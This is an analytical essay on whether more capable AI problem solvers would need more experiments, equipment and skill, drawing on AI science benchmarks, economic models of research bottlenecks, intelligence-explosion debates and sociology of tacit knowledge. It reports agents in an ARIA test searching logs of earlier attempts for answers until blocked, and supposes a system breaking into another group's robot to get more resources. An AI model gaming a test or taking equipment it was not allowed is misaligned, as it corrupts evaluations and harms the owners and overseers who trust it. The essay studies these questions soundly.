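Most AI systems have been trained on so much science that it's hard to tell whether they have worked out a law or remembered it. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by testing them in 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws of motion. An AI agent could place particles in a world, choose when to measure them, and use the results to plan its next round of experiments. To pass, it had to predict the paths of new particles to within about 10 percent and explain the law correctly.

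Claude Opus 4.7, the best of eleven models, passed about a quarter of the worlds on a single attempt and half of them at least once in five attempts. It did better when it chose its own experiments than when the researchers placed the particles at random, so its thinking made each experiment more informative. It also kept improving as the researchers raised its limit from 2 rounds to 16. GPT-5.5 did better than Claude with few rounds, but its explanations hardly improved after the fourth. Wiemann and colleagues suspect that it settled on a law early and then adjusted the numbers.

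They attribute most failures to insufficient experimentation. In one world the force varied over time, and the agent measured at too few moments to notice. Agents could choose when to measure, so better planning might have exposed the pattern without more rounds. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released much stronger models, which may make fewer mistakes of this kind.

*Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes a similar test by ARIA, a British agency that funds research. Its AI system had up to 24 hours to discover about five rules in each of five imaginary worlds. With GPT-5.5, it found all five rules of an invented chemistry, but no more than three in the ecology, physics and genetics worlds. In early runs, agents sometimes searched the logs of previous attempts for answers, which spoiled the test, and ARIA had to block their access. But using old data took less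 effort than running new experiments, and it was also the first method on Yudkowsky and Soares's list.

### Where simulation runs out

A simulation can replace an experiment only if a computer can solve the equations. Computational physicists such as titotal often know the right equation but can't solve it. For electrons in a crystal, the equation is Schrödinger's, which determines the band gap, a range of energies that the electrons can't have. The band gap sets the colour of an LED and affects how well a solar cell works.

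The smallest unit of table salt, one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, has 28 electrons. Suppose a physicist divides space into a coarse grid with 10 points in each of the three directions, so that each electron has 10³ possible positions. The exact quantum state needs a number for every combination of positions, or

(10³)²⁸ = 10⁸⁴ numbers

which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Physicists therefore use approximations. The cheapest common one often gives a band gap of half the true size. A much better one, called GW, takes a time that grows with roughly the fourth power of the number of electrons. If it needs 100 minutes for 100 electrons, it will need about two years for 1,000 and 19,000 years for 10,000. At that point it makes more sense to grow the crystal and measure it.

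*10 quick takes about AGI*, a 2023 blog post, gives a general reply to such arguments. Results about how hard a problem is to compute mostly concern methods that work for every case, as the cases grow. A solver with a practical goal needs an answer about one material, and that material may allow a shortcut. AlphaFold found a shortcut for proteins after decades of disappointing physics simulations, which is a reason to doubt that today's approximations are the best possible. A large enough quantum computer might also help, but it would have to be built first.

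But AlphaFold's developers needed measured structures to train and check it, and most approximations depend on measurements in the same way. Physicists trust the GW approximation for a new crystal because its predictions have been close to measurements of other crystals, but they can't be sure the new one isn't an exception.

The equations also leave out particular facts about the world. They describe pure silicon, but real silicon contains impurities that vary from lump to lump. The laws of physics don't specify which mutations a patient's tumour has, so a solver will need a sample to find out.

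Chaotic systems, which Amodei includes among his limits, are hard to predict even with perfect equations and unlimited computing power, so weather forecasters feed new observations into their models several times a day. But a solver often needs only an average. For example, estimating how tightly a drug will stick to a protein doesn't require following every water molecule around it.

Yudkowsky and Soares give robotics as an example of simulation, since modern AI systems can sometimes learn to control a robot without practicing on a real one. Engineers often vary the friction, weights and delays at random in the simulator so that the controller can work across a range of real values. This greatly reduces the number of trials needed on real robots. It works because mechanics is well understood and a simulated fall does no damage. Nobody has a simulator of the human body that would let a company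 do the same with a drug.

### Relativity, satellites and the genome

Yudkowsky and Soares give general relativity as a case where the wait for an experiment didn't delay progress. They count eight years until the first test on new data, in which astronomers photographed stars near the sun during the eclipse of 29 May 1919 and measured how far the sun's gravity bent their light. But Einstein finished the theory in November 1915, less than four years before the eclipse. Eight years would fit if they counted from 1911, when he first calculated how far the sun should bend starlight seen during an eclipse. His answer was a little under 0.9 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), half the correct value of 1.75, because he had allowed for gravity's effect on time but didn't yet know that it also curves space.

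German astronomers travelled to Crimea to measure the bending of starlight at an eclipse in August 1914. The First World War broke out while they were there, and the Russian authorities detained them. If they had succeeded, their measurements would have contradicted the only prediction Einstein had made of its size by then.

The corrected date makes the case stronger in one way, because Einstein doubled his prediction by thinking, without any new measurement of starlight. He could also test his theory against old data. Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory can explain, and Einstein's finished theory gave that figure with no adjustable parameters. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that this was good evidence, whether or not it was new. But Einstein could do without a new experiment in 1915 largely because astronomers had spent well over a century collecting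 observations of Mercury.

It's unclear whether current AI systems could make the same leap. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, agrees that Einstein had too little data to find his theory by looking for patterns, but argues that language models can't invent new starting assumptions as he did. In May 2026, AI disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős that had stood for 80 years. According to 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan considers this a real conceptual advance, but one that combined ideas already in the mathematical literature. 张 also describes an independent researcher who tried to test the question directly by training a model only on text from before 1900 and giving it clues such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model mostly failed, though it once suggested that light breaks up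 into many separate pulses, which is close to the quantum theory of light. One person's model is a poor guide to what the largest systems could do, and those systems can't easily be tested the same way because they were trained on text about relativity.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that a faster civilisation could have tested the theory sooner, by building telescopes to look at black holes or, if it already had spaceflight, by checking the clocks on satellites in less than a day. Satellite clocks would have been a poor test, because they mainly show the effect of gravity on time, which Einstein had right in 1911, so his half-correct theory would have passed too. Either test would also have required far more equipment than the 1919 astronomers took on their ships.

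They also describe the first GPS satellites as carrying two clocks, one adjusted for relativity and one not, as an example of building something that works either way. The arrangement was a little different. The test satellite NTS-2, launched in 1977, had a device that could correct its atomic clock for relativity, and engineers left it off at first. They measured the clock for about 20 days, found that it ran fast by almost exactly the predicted amount, and then switched the correction on. With this design, the engineers didn't have to settle the question before launch, but they still needed an observation to know which setting to use.

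Yudkowsky and Soares use the Human Genome Project, an international effort to read all of human DNA, as an example of people noticing bottlenecks and removing them. Its planners expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion, and it finished in 2003, two years early and about $300 million under budget. Yudkowsky and Soares credit improved methods and equipment, and the equipment mattered a great deal. In the late 1990s the laboratories bought hundreds of new automated sequencing machines, which produced most of the draft sequence in just over a year before June 2000. Competition from Celera, a private company, also sped up the project.

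Even then they left out about 8 percent of the genome, much of it long stretches of repeated DNA. Their machines read DNA in pieces of several hundred letters, and pieces from the middle of a long repeat look alike, so researchers couldn't work out how they fitted together. Another group published the missing parts in 2022, using machines that read much longer pieces. Better software helped, but it needed the longer pieces as input.

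### Saving experiments by building things

Yudkowsky and Soares's methods all reduce the time or the number of tests, but they don't all reduce the resources that a solver needs.

| Method | What it saves | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Reread old data | New tests | Thought, and access to data that others paid for |
| Simulate | New tests | Computing power, and measurements to set up and check the simulation |
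| Find a faster test | Time | Thought, and sometimes a new instrument |
| Run quick tests in parallel | Time | More equipment and materials at once |
| Combine tests | Tests and materials | Thought, and a way to mix samples |
| Build faster apparatus | Time, and often labour | Parts, and people or machines to assemble them |
| Build for every hypothesis | The test itself | Extra hardware for each possibility |

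Rereading data comes closest to reducing the number of experiments by thought alone, followed closely by combining tests. Running tests in parallel uses more experiments to get an answer sooner. If a quick test is wrong 10 percent of the time, a technician who runs it five times and goes with the majority will be wrong a little under 1 percent of the time, as long as the errors are independent. She may get her answer in an hour instead of a week, but she uses five sets of cells, and five machines if she runs all the tests at once. The extra tests won't help if the errors have a common cause, such as a contaminated batch of cells.

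Problem solvers who build a solution that works under every hypothesis don't need to test which one is true, because no result would change their decision. This approach works well for a satellite, where a second setting adds little weight, but badly for a medicine, because a pill containing the ten best candidates would also have the side effects of all ten.

The bacterium that makes every drug on the list would save a lot of laboratory work, because one order would replace many. But designing it, checking that it makes the right molecules and keeping it alive is mostly laboratory work too. A solver may have to run a long series of experiments to build the bacterium before it can use it to reduce later ones.

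This building doesn't count as resource acquisition if the solver stays within its allotment. Suppose the system in the tumour example designs a machine that tests compounds forty times as fast as its robot. It no longer needs thirty-nine more robots, but it needs the parts for the new machine. If its budget covers them, it can build the machine. If not, it can show the company the design and ask for the parts. The system faces the old choice between giving up and acquiring what it lacks only if the company refuses, and by then it may need the parts for one machine instead of thirty-nine robots.

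## Does more intelligence make laboratories more valuable?

A solver that thinks better can often manage with fewer experiments. But it may also learn more from each one, which would make a laboratory more useful to it. Economists call two inputs complementary if having more of one raises the value of the other. For example, a baker with a tonne of flour gains more from a second oven than a baker with one bag. If thought and experiments are complementary, a very intelligent system would gain more from extra robots than a human chemist would. That would strengthen step 4 of the argument, that acquiring resources serves the goal better than the alternatives.

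### A model with two inputs

Let *T* be how fast a solver thinks and *E* how fast it can run experiments, with both equal to 1 at the start. Suppose that a project is half thinking and half experiments, and the solver can't skip either. Then

progress = 1 / (0.5/*T* + 0.5/*E*)

This is the same formula as for the shopping trip, except that both halves can now get faster. Doubling *E* from 1 to 2 raises progress from 1 to 1.33 when *T* = 1, and from 1.98 to 3.92 when *T* = 100. The fast thinker gains more because it was spending nearly all its time waiting for the laboratory.

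Now suppose that the solver can get the same results by calculating them or by measuring them, so that thought and experiments replace each other:

progress = (*T* + *E*) / 2

Doubling *E* adds 50 percent to progress when *T* = 1, but only about 1 percent when *T* = 100. The bigger laboratory produces the same number of results in both cases, but they make up a much smaller share of the fast thinker's progress. Whether intelligence makes laboratories more or less important therefore depends on which formula is more accurate.

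How much a solver gains from a bigger laboratory also differs from how much laboratory it needs. Where thought and experiments are complementary, a solver with *T* = 1 needs *E* = 3 to progress at a rate of 1.5. A solver with *T* = 100 needs only about 0.76 to progress at the same rate, and more thinking can't reduce that below 0.75. But the faster thinker can also reach a rate of 4 if *E* is a little over 2, while the slower one can't reach that rate with any number of laboratories because its thinking limits it to a rate of 2.

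Suppose both solvers have an allotment of *E* = 1. For the easier goal, better thinking removes the shortfall, so the solver no longer has a reason to acquire anything. For the harder goal, a second laboratory would have been no help before, but better thinking makes it worth having. Complementary inputs therefore support the argument from experiments mainly when the goal is very ambitious or has no natural end.

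### Jones's model of AI in research

Real projects involve many tasks, and AI may do some of them brilliantly and others not at all. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, describes a project by the share of tasks that machines do, how well they do them, and a number θ for how badly the slowest tasks hold up the rest. "Machines" includes microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. If *r*(*j*) is the amount of work done on task *j*, then

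progress is proportional to [ average of *r*(*j*)^θ ]^(1/θ)

With θ = 1 this is an ordinary average, so excellent work on one task makes up for poor work on another. With θ = −1 it is the harmonic mean, the kind of average used in the half-thinking, half-experiments formula. As θ falls towards minus infinity, the overall pace approaches that of the slowest task.

The laboratory in the model divides a fixed budget between tasks to make the fastest progress. Jones assumes that a third of the budget goes to machines, since people account for roughly two-thirds of research spending in American and international statistics. When θ = −1, the best division gives each task a share of the budget equal to its share of the delay, which makes his results easy to check.

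Suppose all the machines become infinitely good. The third of the delay due to them disappears, so the project runs 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory can also spend the machines' third of the budget on people, who then get through 1.5 times as much work. Together, these changes make the project 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as fast.

| What machines do infinitely well | Share of the original delay that remains | Progress multiplied by |
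|---|---|---|
| Half of the machine tasks | 5/6 | 1.44 |
| All machine tasks | 2/3 | 2.25 |
| All machine tasks and 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 4 |
| All machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 225 |

The figure of 1.44 is for AI that does only half of the machine tasks and leaves the microscopes and centrifuges as they were. In Jones's model, doing more of the tasks matters much more than doing a few superbly. With θ = −1, machines have to take over about half of what human researchers now do to speed up progress tenfold, however clever the machines are. Jones concludes that the millions of fast AI geniuses Amodei imagines won't produce a tenfold speed-up if more than half of researchers' tasks can't be done on a computer.

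The ceiling of 225 requires infinitely good laboratory equipment as well as infinitely good AI. If AI takes over 90 percent of human tasks but half of the machine tasks stay as they were, the same arithmetic gives a ceiling of about 18. The unimproved equipment's share of the budget would rise from 17 percent to 71 percent. In this model, the benefit of a small improvement in equipment is proportional to that share, so a 1 percent improvement would speed up progress by 0.71 percent instead of 0.17 percent, about four times as much.

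These results depend heavily on θ. Changing θ from −1 to −0.5 raises the ceiling from 225 to 3,375. Jones's main evidence for −1 is his earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor of hundreds of scientific and technical fields. They found θ below zero in every field and about −1 in the typical one. But they estimated it from differences between people on a team, so they measured how much a weak colleague holds back a strong one. The effect of a microscope shortage on a highly intelligent AI system might be larger or smaller.

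Jones also points out that his computer takes a minute to do a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't sped up nearly as much. This is good evidence of a bottleneck, but it doesn't show whether economists lack data, ideas or something else.

The model also takes prices as fixed. That is reasonable for one laboratory, but if every laboratory got the same AI at once, they would all want more equipment and bid up its price.

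### Where the returns to intelligence level off

A neuroscientist and an economist, Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, apply the same idea to the whole economy. They divide production into a physical part *P* and an intelligence part *I*. The physical part consists of things that act on the world, such as an arm or the shovel of an excavator. Intelligence makes them less wasteful, but once an excavator is digging as well as it physically can, a cleverer driver won't move any more earth. Their formula for output *Y* is

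*Y* = [ τ*P*^ρ + (1 − τ)*I*^ρ ]^(1/ρ)

where τ is the weight of the physical part and ρ has the same role as Jones's θ. If ρ is below zero, the two parts are complementary, and output can't rise above τ^(1/ρ) × *P* however large *I* becomes. If ρ is above zero, output can grow without limit. The half-thinking, half-experiments formula is the case where τ = 0.5 and ρ = −1, and its ceiling is twice *E*.

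Complementary inputs also limit how valuable laboratories can become. In the two-input model with *E* = 1, a small increase in *E* raises progress by 0.5 times as much when *T* = 1, 1.96 times as much when *T* = 100, and no more than 2 times as much for any *T*. A system that thinks a million times as fast as a human would gain only slightly more from an extra robot than a system that thinks a hundred times as fast.

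Kording and Marinescu cite several kinds of evidence that returns to intelligence level off. In a famous American study, most children with very high IQs did well in life, but not spectacularly, and the study had rejected two future Nobel laureates because their scores were too low. Research productivity has been falling by 8 to 10 percent a year across many fields, despite more scientists and better computers. Danish workers who used AI chatbots saved only about 3 percent of their time.

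None of this is strong evidence about laboratories. Differences in IQ between people are small compared with the difference between *T* = 1 and *T* = 100. Research productivity would fall once scientists had found the easy ideas, even if they had all the equipment they could use. The chatbots in the Danish study were much weaker than the AI systems of late 2026, which can often complete a day's programming on their own. For ρ, Kording and Marinescu use an estimate of how easily American factories replace workers with machines.

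### Does AI research run out of computing power?

AI research is convenient for testing these models because its experiments run on computers. Researchers train a small AI model with some change to its design or data and see whether it does better. Their laboratory is a data centre, which they expand by getting more chips.

The question has attracted attention because AI systems that can do AI research might improve the software behind AI, which would make them better researchers, and so on. Some people expect this feedback loop to accelerate sharply even with a fixed stock of chips, which they call a software intelligence explosion. If experiments are a strong enough bottleneck, the loop will stall until someone supplies more chips.

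*Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, argues that experiments are a bottleneck. Computing power for AI experiments and the efficiency of AI software have both been growing three- or fourfold a year, faster than in other areas of software, which suggests that experiments matter. According to the post, nobody has a good estimate of how far insight can replace experiments. As a stand-in, it uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, which the economists Oberfield and Raval estimated for workers and machines in American manufacturing. Two inputs largely replace each other when their elasticity σ is above 1 and are complements when it is below 1. In the earlier formula, ρ = 1 − 1/σ, so an elasticity of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4.

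Kording and Marinescu took their ρ from the same two economists, so the two arguments don't confirm each other. Both rely on factories.

Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He worked out how much faster AI software could improve if the number of AI researchers became infinite while the chips stayed the same, giving the two inputs equal weight:

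| ρ | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times |
| −0.5 | 4 times |
| −0.4 | about 6 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 0 | no limit |

Davidson finds any limit below 10 implausible. Unlimited brilliant researchers could design better experiments, stop the unpromising ones early and remove waste at every stage. They could also run smaller experiments, an option with no equivalent in a washing machine factory. He also notes that economists estimate ρ from cases where the number of workers per machine varies about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply researchers many thousands of times. Those estimates are also based on hiring more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. His best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, which would let progress accelerate a long way before a shortage of chips slowed it down. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance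 that software alone could achieve the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training computing power within a year.

He gives good reasons to distrust the factory figure, but he bases his own range on intuition and conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help. Some researchers' intuitions count against his view. Most AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the running time of experiments as the main limit on faster progress.

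Davidson's most interesting objection is that the scarce input is experiments, not chips. If AI software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so a laboratory can do more research without acquiring more resources. This doesn't help if the useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest models, because those models keep growing. A crux of the dispute, according to Josephson in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, is whether improvements found in small models carry over to large ones.

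Some evidence suggests that small experiments can mislead. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes a comparison of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with an older design called the LSTM. In a small test, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach the same performance. In a test about thirty times as large, it needed 26 times as much. A researcher who ran only the small test would have badly underestimated the transformer, though running both could have revealed that the transformer's advantage was growing.

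Davidson adds that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. Researchers could therefore run fewer near-full-size experiments than they could ten years earlier, yet progress hadn't slowed.

### Estimates of the key parameter

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate the elasticity from AI companies. They looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of computing power and staff as prices changed between 2014 and 2024. Their estimate was 2.58 in one version of the model and −0.10 in the other.

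The difference comes from what they counted. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies used far more of it per researcher, which looks like chips replacing people. But the largest models also grew so fast that an experiment near their size became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, experiments and researchers looked like almost perfect complements. (An elasticity can't really be negative, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.)

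They had only 27 yearly observations. They also had to assume, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training its models. As they admit, this amounts to assuming that the number of near-full-size experiments never changed. So we can't tell from the data which version is right, and more thought makes experiments more important in one version but less important in the other.

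The feedback loop in AI research can sustain itself if doubling research effort more than doubles the efficiency of AI software. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, find that it probably does in three areas of AI, as long as research effort means only thinking. But they estimate that computing power makes up about two-thirds of the effective input. Including it cuts the returns to thinking to a third, and all their estimates fall below the threshold. They don't put much trust in either set of figures, and recommend giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets to see how much each can discover.

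More recent work hasn't settled the matter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds an explosion in 49 percent of simulations, but its model expressly leaves out the computing power that experiments need. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calls the evidence on computing power mixed and asks for more data from AI companies. Its coauthors include Davidson, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki.

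Two direct tests of AI systems are more informative, though both are small. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well a researcher chooses experiments. It gave AI models and human experts eight research problems, with up to 40 hours on one powerful chip for each attempt. A separate AI system did all the programming, so only the choice and interpretation of experiments differed. The best human expert needed 2.3 times as much chip time as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025, this ratio has doubled about every three months for the best models.

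The models' final scores have improved much more slowly, with their ratio to the experts' scores doubling about every 14.6 months. This roughly matches the two-input model's prediction that, when the inputs are complementary, better thinking quickly reduces the number of experiments needed to reach a fixed goal but raises the best achievable result much less. However, the scores have no natural unit, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable.

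In the other test, the solver was limited more by its thinking than by its equipment. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), researchers gave OpenAI's Codex agent much faster chips for eight research projects. An automated reviewer's average score for the resulting papers went from 4.51 to 4.26, so the better laboratory brought no consistent improvement. The researchers concluded that the agent's weakness was in designing experiments. A solver that chooses experiments badly has little reason to acquire a bigger laboratory, but newer models that choose experiments better may have more reason to do so.

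### Resources for particular technologies

Even with a reliable value for ρ, we wouldn't know how many robots a cancer drug requires. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (July 2026) says that almost nobody makes such estimates. People have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but much less about how difficult it would be to develop particular technologies, such as molecular machines or interstellar probes. The article also says that the known bottlenecks don't clearly seem strong enough to stop automated AI research from accelerating, which is a softer view than the one in Epoch AI's earlier post.

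It proposes choosing one technology, defining it precisely, stating assumptions about the AI (how many copies, how fast, with what access to machinery), and estimating the time or resources the AI would need. It reports finding only one public example, Damon Binder's work on solar power. Binder designed a minimal system for an economy with plenty of robot labour and calculated that it could double in size within weeks.

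Estimates like Binder's are easier to make for building something than for discovering how to build it. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. He couldn't use his equation to predict how many engines would fail during development, and drug developers can't predict how many of their candidates will fail either. Without at least a rough estimate of what a solver needs, we can't say whether its allotment is too small, as step 3 of the argument claims.

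### Value and ownership

In all these models, *E* counts the experiments performed, regardless of who owns the equipment. Jones's laboratory has a fixed budget and buys what it needs at market prices. It can't seek a larger budget or steal equipment, because the equations don't include those options. Kording and Marinescu add up the physical inputs of a whole economy, regardless of who holds them.

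In the tumour example, *E* rises from 1 to 2 if the company buys a second robot, if a contract laboratory runs the extra tests, or if the system breaks into another group's robot at night. All three have the same value in the models. If a second robot would nearly double the system's progress, the company that wants the compound has a good reason to buy one itself.

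## What do experimenters need besides ideas, and how have people obtained it?

Real experimenters can buy robots and reagents, as Jones's laboratory does, but they also need skills they can't order. Most of them spend money that someone else has agreed to give them.

### Skill that people can't write down

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, started from the observation that people know things they can't tell. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to explain how, and may even have a completely wrong theory about it. Medical students can memorise the symptoms of every disease in the textbook, but the list is useless until they learn to apply it at the bedside.

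Polanyi accepted that such skills can be partly described. Researchers can study a skilled worker's movements and identify the separate acts, which may help with training. But a learner who has practised every act still has to find the knack of combining them, which a teacher can't put into words.

Machines can pick up some knowledge of this kind. For instance, AI systems learn to recognise faces from examples, without anyone writing down the rules. But they need examples to learn from, and scientists publish papers about their experiments far more often than films of themselves doing the experiments.

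### The laser that nobody built from a paper

The sociologist Harry Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, followed a group of laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970 after keeping it secret for two years. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and someone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

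In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. He interviewed people at all of them, and later at the five North American laboratories that had helped bring the technique to Britain. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with access to internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that had a working laser. Scientists twice tried to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser, and both attempts failed.

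Scientists deliberately withheld some of the missing knowledge, so not all of it was tacit. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to show that its authors have done the work, but never enough to let anyone else do it. Other scientists answered their visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, which was an effective way to withhold information because the visitors didn't know what to ask.

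But the builders often didn't know what mattered either. One laser worked only because of an electrical property of its transformer that everyone thought insignificant, and a visitor from the Canadian laboratory noticed this only because of his previous experience. Another laboratory gave out equations for the shape of its electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be extremely accurate. One group found these electrodes impossible to make, but a second British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that cooperation could have saved about six months and £2,000.

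Collins's study doesn't prove that nobody could have built the laser from the literature. Scientists who could telephone for help had little reason to persevere with the papers. A British and a French laboratory were also only about six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced version. Collins chose a new field, where few people had learned the relevant skills as students, and he admits this probably made his case look stronger than it would elsewhere.

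### Thirty-seven minutes of ringing

His later study concerns a much harder experiment. Physicists who were designing detectors for gravitational waves wanted mirrors made of a material with a high quality factor, or *Q*, which measures how slowly an object stops ringing after someone strikes it. The time it takes to lose half its amplitude is

*t* = *Q* ln 2 / (π*f*)

where *f* is the number of vibrations per second. A group at Moscow State University had reported values of *Q* up to 400 million for sapphire. At 40,000 vibrations a second, such a crystal would take about 37 minutes to lose half its amplitude. For nearly twenty years no one outside Moscow managed more than about 50 million, or less than five minutes, according to Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*. (He speaks of ringing that lasts for tens of years, but he seems to have read *Q* as a number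 of seconds.)

The experimenters hang the crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, set it vibrating and watch the vibration fade. Friction in the thread, at the clamp or in the remaining air makes it fade sooner, so nearly every mistake produces a reading that is too low.

In 1998 a team from Glasgow University spent a week in Moscow, and then a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. They didn't measure a high *Q* on either visit. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow team tried it with twenty different suspensions over three weeks without success. When they wrote to him, he looked in his notebooks and found that this crystal wasn't as good as he had said. He came back in the summer of 1999 with another piece, and after a week's work they measured a *Q* above 100 million. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement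 in California with no Russian present.

Collins distinguishes five kinds of knowledge that people can pass on through personal contact. Examples from his two studies show how different they are:

| Kind | What stops people from writing it down | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | They want to keep it, or the journal has no room. | Hosts showed laser builders only part of the apparatus. |
| Mismatched salience | The two sides pay attention to different things. | Checkhov used a much shorter thread than the Glasgow team, which made unwanted vibrations in it easier to avoid. |
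| Ostensive | They can show it but have no exact words for it. | The thread needed just the right amount of grease. |
| Unrecognised | They don't know that it matters. | Laser builders overlooked the transformer. |
| Uncognised | They do it without knowing how. | People speak their native language grammatically. |

The grease came from pork fat or from the experimenters themselves. Checkhov would draw the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear, and the Glasgow team found that only some of them had suitable skin. They also learned to save time by using a weaker vacuum until the final measurement. The team's leader, though, thought they had mostly learned patience. Before, they had accepted a result after a morning of similar readings, whereas Checkhov would keep making tiny adjustments for days.

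Patience only makes sense if the high reading is possible, and the team had to trust that it was. They believed Checkhov for months without seeing one, even after he changed his story about the crystal. Collins remarks that an excuse like that would have almost discredited a claim about the paranormal. The team trusted Checkhov because they had spent a week watching him improve their apparatus, and that trust kept them working until they succeeded.

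Visits weren't the only way to acquire the skill, since an Australian group reported in July 1999 that it had repeated the Russian result independently. A solver without a teacher can often learn by trial and error, but that takes more crystals, more laboratory time and more failed runs. Help from a skilled person therefore reduces the resources a solver needs, just as good thinking does. The skill is also difficult to steal, because someone who broke into the Moscow laboratory and took the sapphire and the thread would still have had to learn how much grease to use.

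### A trial with 153 beginners

Collins's scientists were all trained physicists. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether language models could help people with almost no laboratory experience. The research organisation Active Site ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. It recruited 153 beginners, most of them undergraduates, and asked each to work alone on a multi-step cell-biology workflow in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no one taught them the techniques. About half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The others had the internet without AI.

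Only 4 of the 77 people with language models (5.2 percent) completed the core workflow, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6 percent). Subject experts and practised forecasters had predicted 27 percent and 12 percent. With so few successes, the comparison provides little evidence about whether the models help. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

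After seeing these results, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that language models made a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is a modest benefit, but the interval also includes no benefit and a lower chance of success. The group with language models did get further through the work, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

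The results only partly fit the idea that tacit knowledge was the obstacle. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single language model, and a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. But more than half of the internet group completed, without a mentor, a task that experts had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from one. In another task, people often got wrong technical information from the models, which is not a problem of tacit knowledge.

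The models were from mid-2025 and much weaker than those of late 2026, so the figure of 1.4 is a poor guide to what a beginner could do now. Hong and colleagues also warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case. The overall failure rate is more informative for the argument from experiments. The organisers supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, and 94 percent of the participants still didn't complete the core workflow, so a second laboratory would have helped them very little.

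### The cycle of credibility

Skilled experimenters need equipment, and they usually get it by convincing someone that they will use it well. The sociologists Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar described this process as a "cycle of credibility" after Latour spent about two years observing a Californian biology laboratory in the 1970s. Good results lead other scientists to trust a researcher, who can then use that trust to win grants and posts. The researcher can spend the money on equipment and assistants and produce more results.

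They contrasted credibility with reward. A scientist in the laboratory, whom they call Dietrich, had been doing research for about ten years. His papers got fewer than eight citations a year and he had won no awards, so if recognition was his goal, he had failed. But he had trained at a respected university, made some progress in purifying a difficult enzyme, and then moved into a growing field at a famous institute. Institutions in Germany were now offering him space, technicians and independence. The institutions were investing in his future papers rather than rewarding his old ones, and he would lose his credibility if he produced nothing with their money.

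The cycle works the same way whatever a scientist wants. One may hope to cure a disease, another to get tenure and a third to solve a puzzle, but they all need data, and therefore funding and a reputation. This is close to instrumental convergence among humans.

Latour and Woolgar go further and claim that scientists' investments have no ultimate goal except to keep reinvesting what they have accumulated, but their evidence doesn't establish this. They studied a single, unusually well-equipped laboratory, and its members told them about particular problems they wanted to solve. If scientists have to go through the cycle of accumulating and reinvesting to reach their goals, they would all do so whether or not they had come to value it for its own sake.

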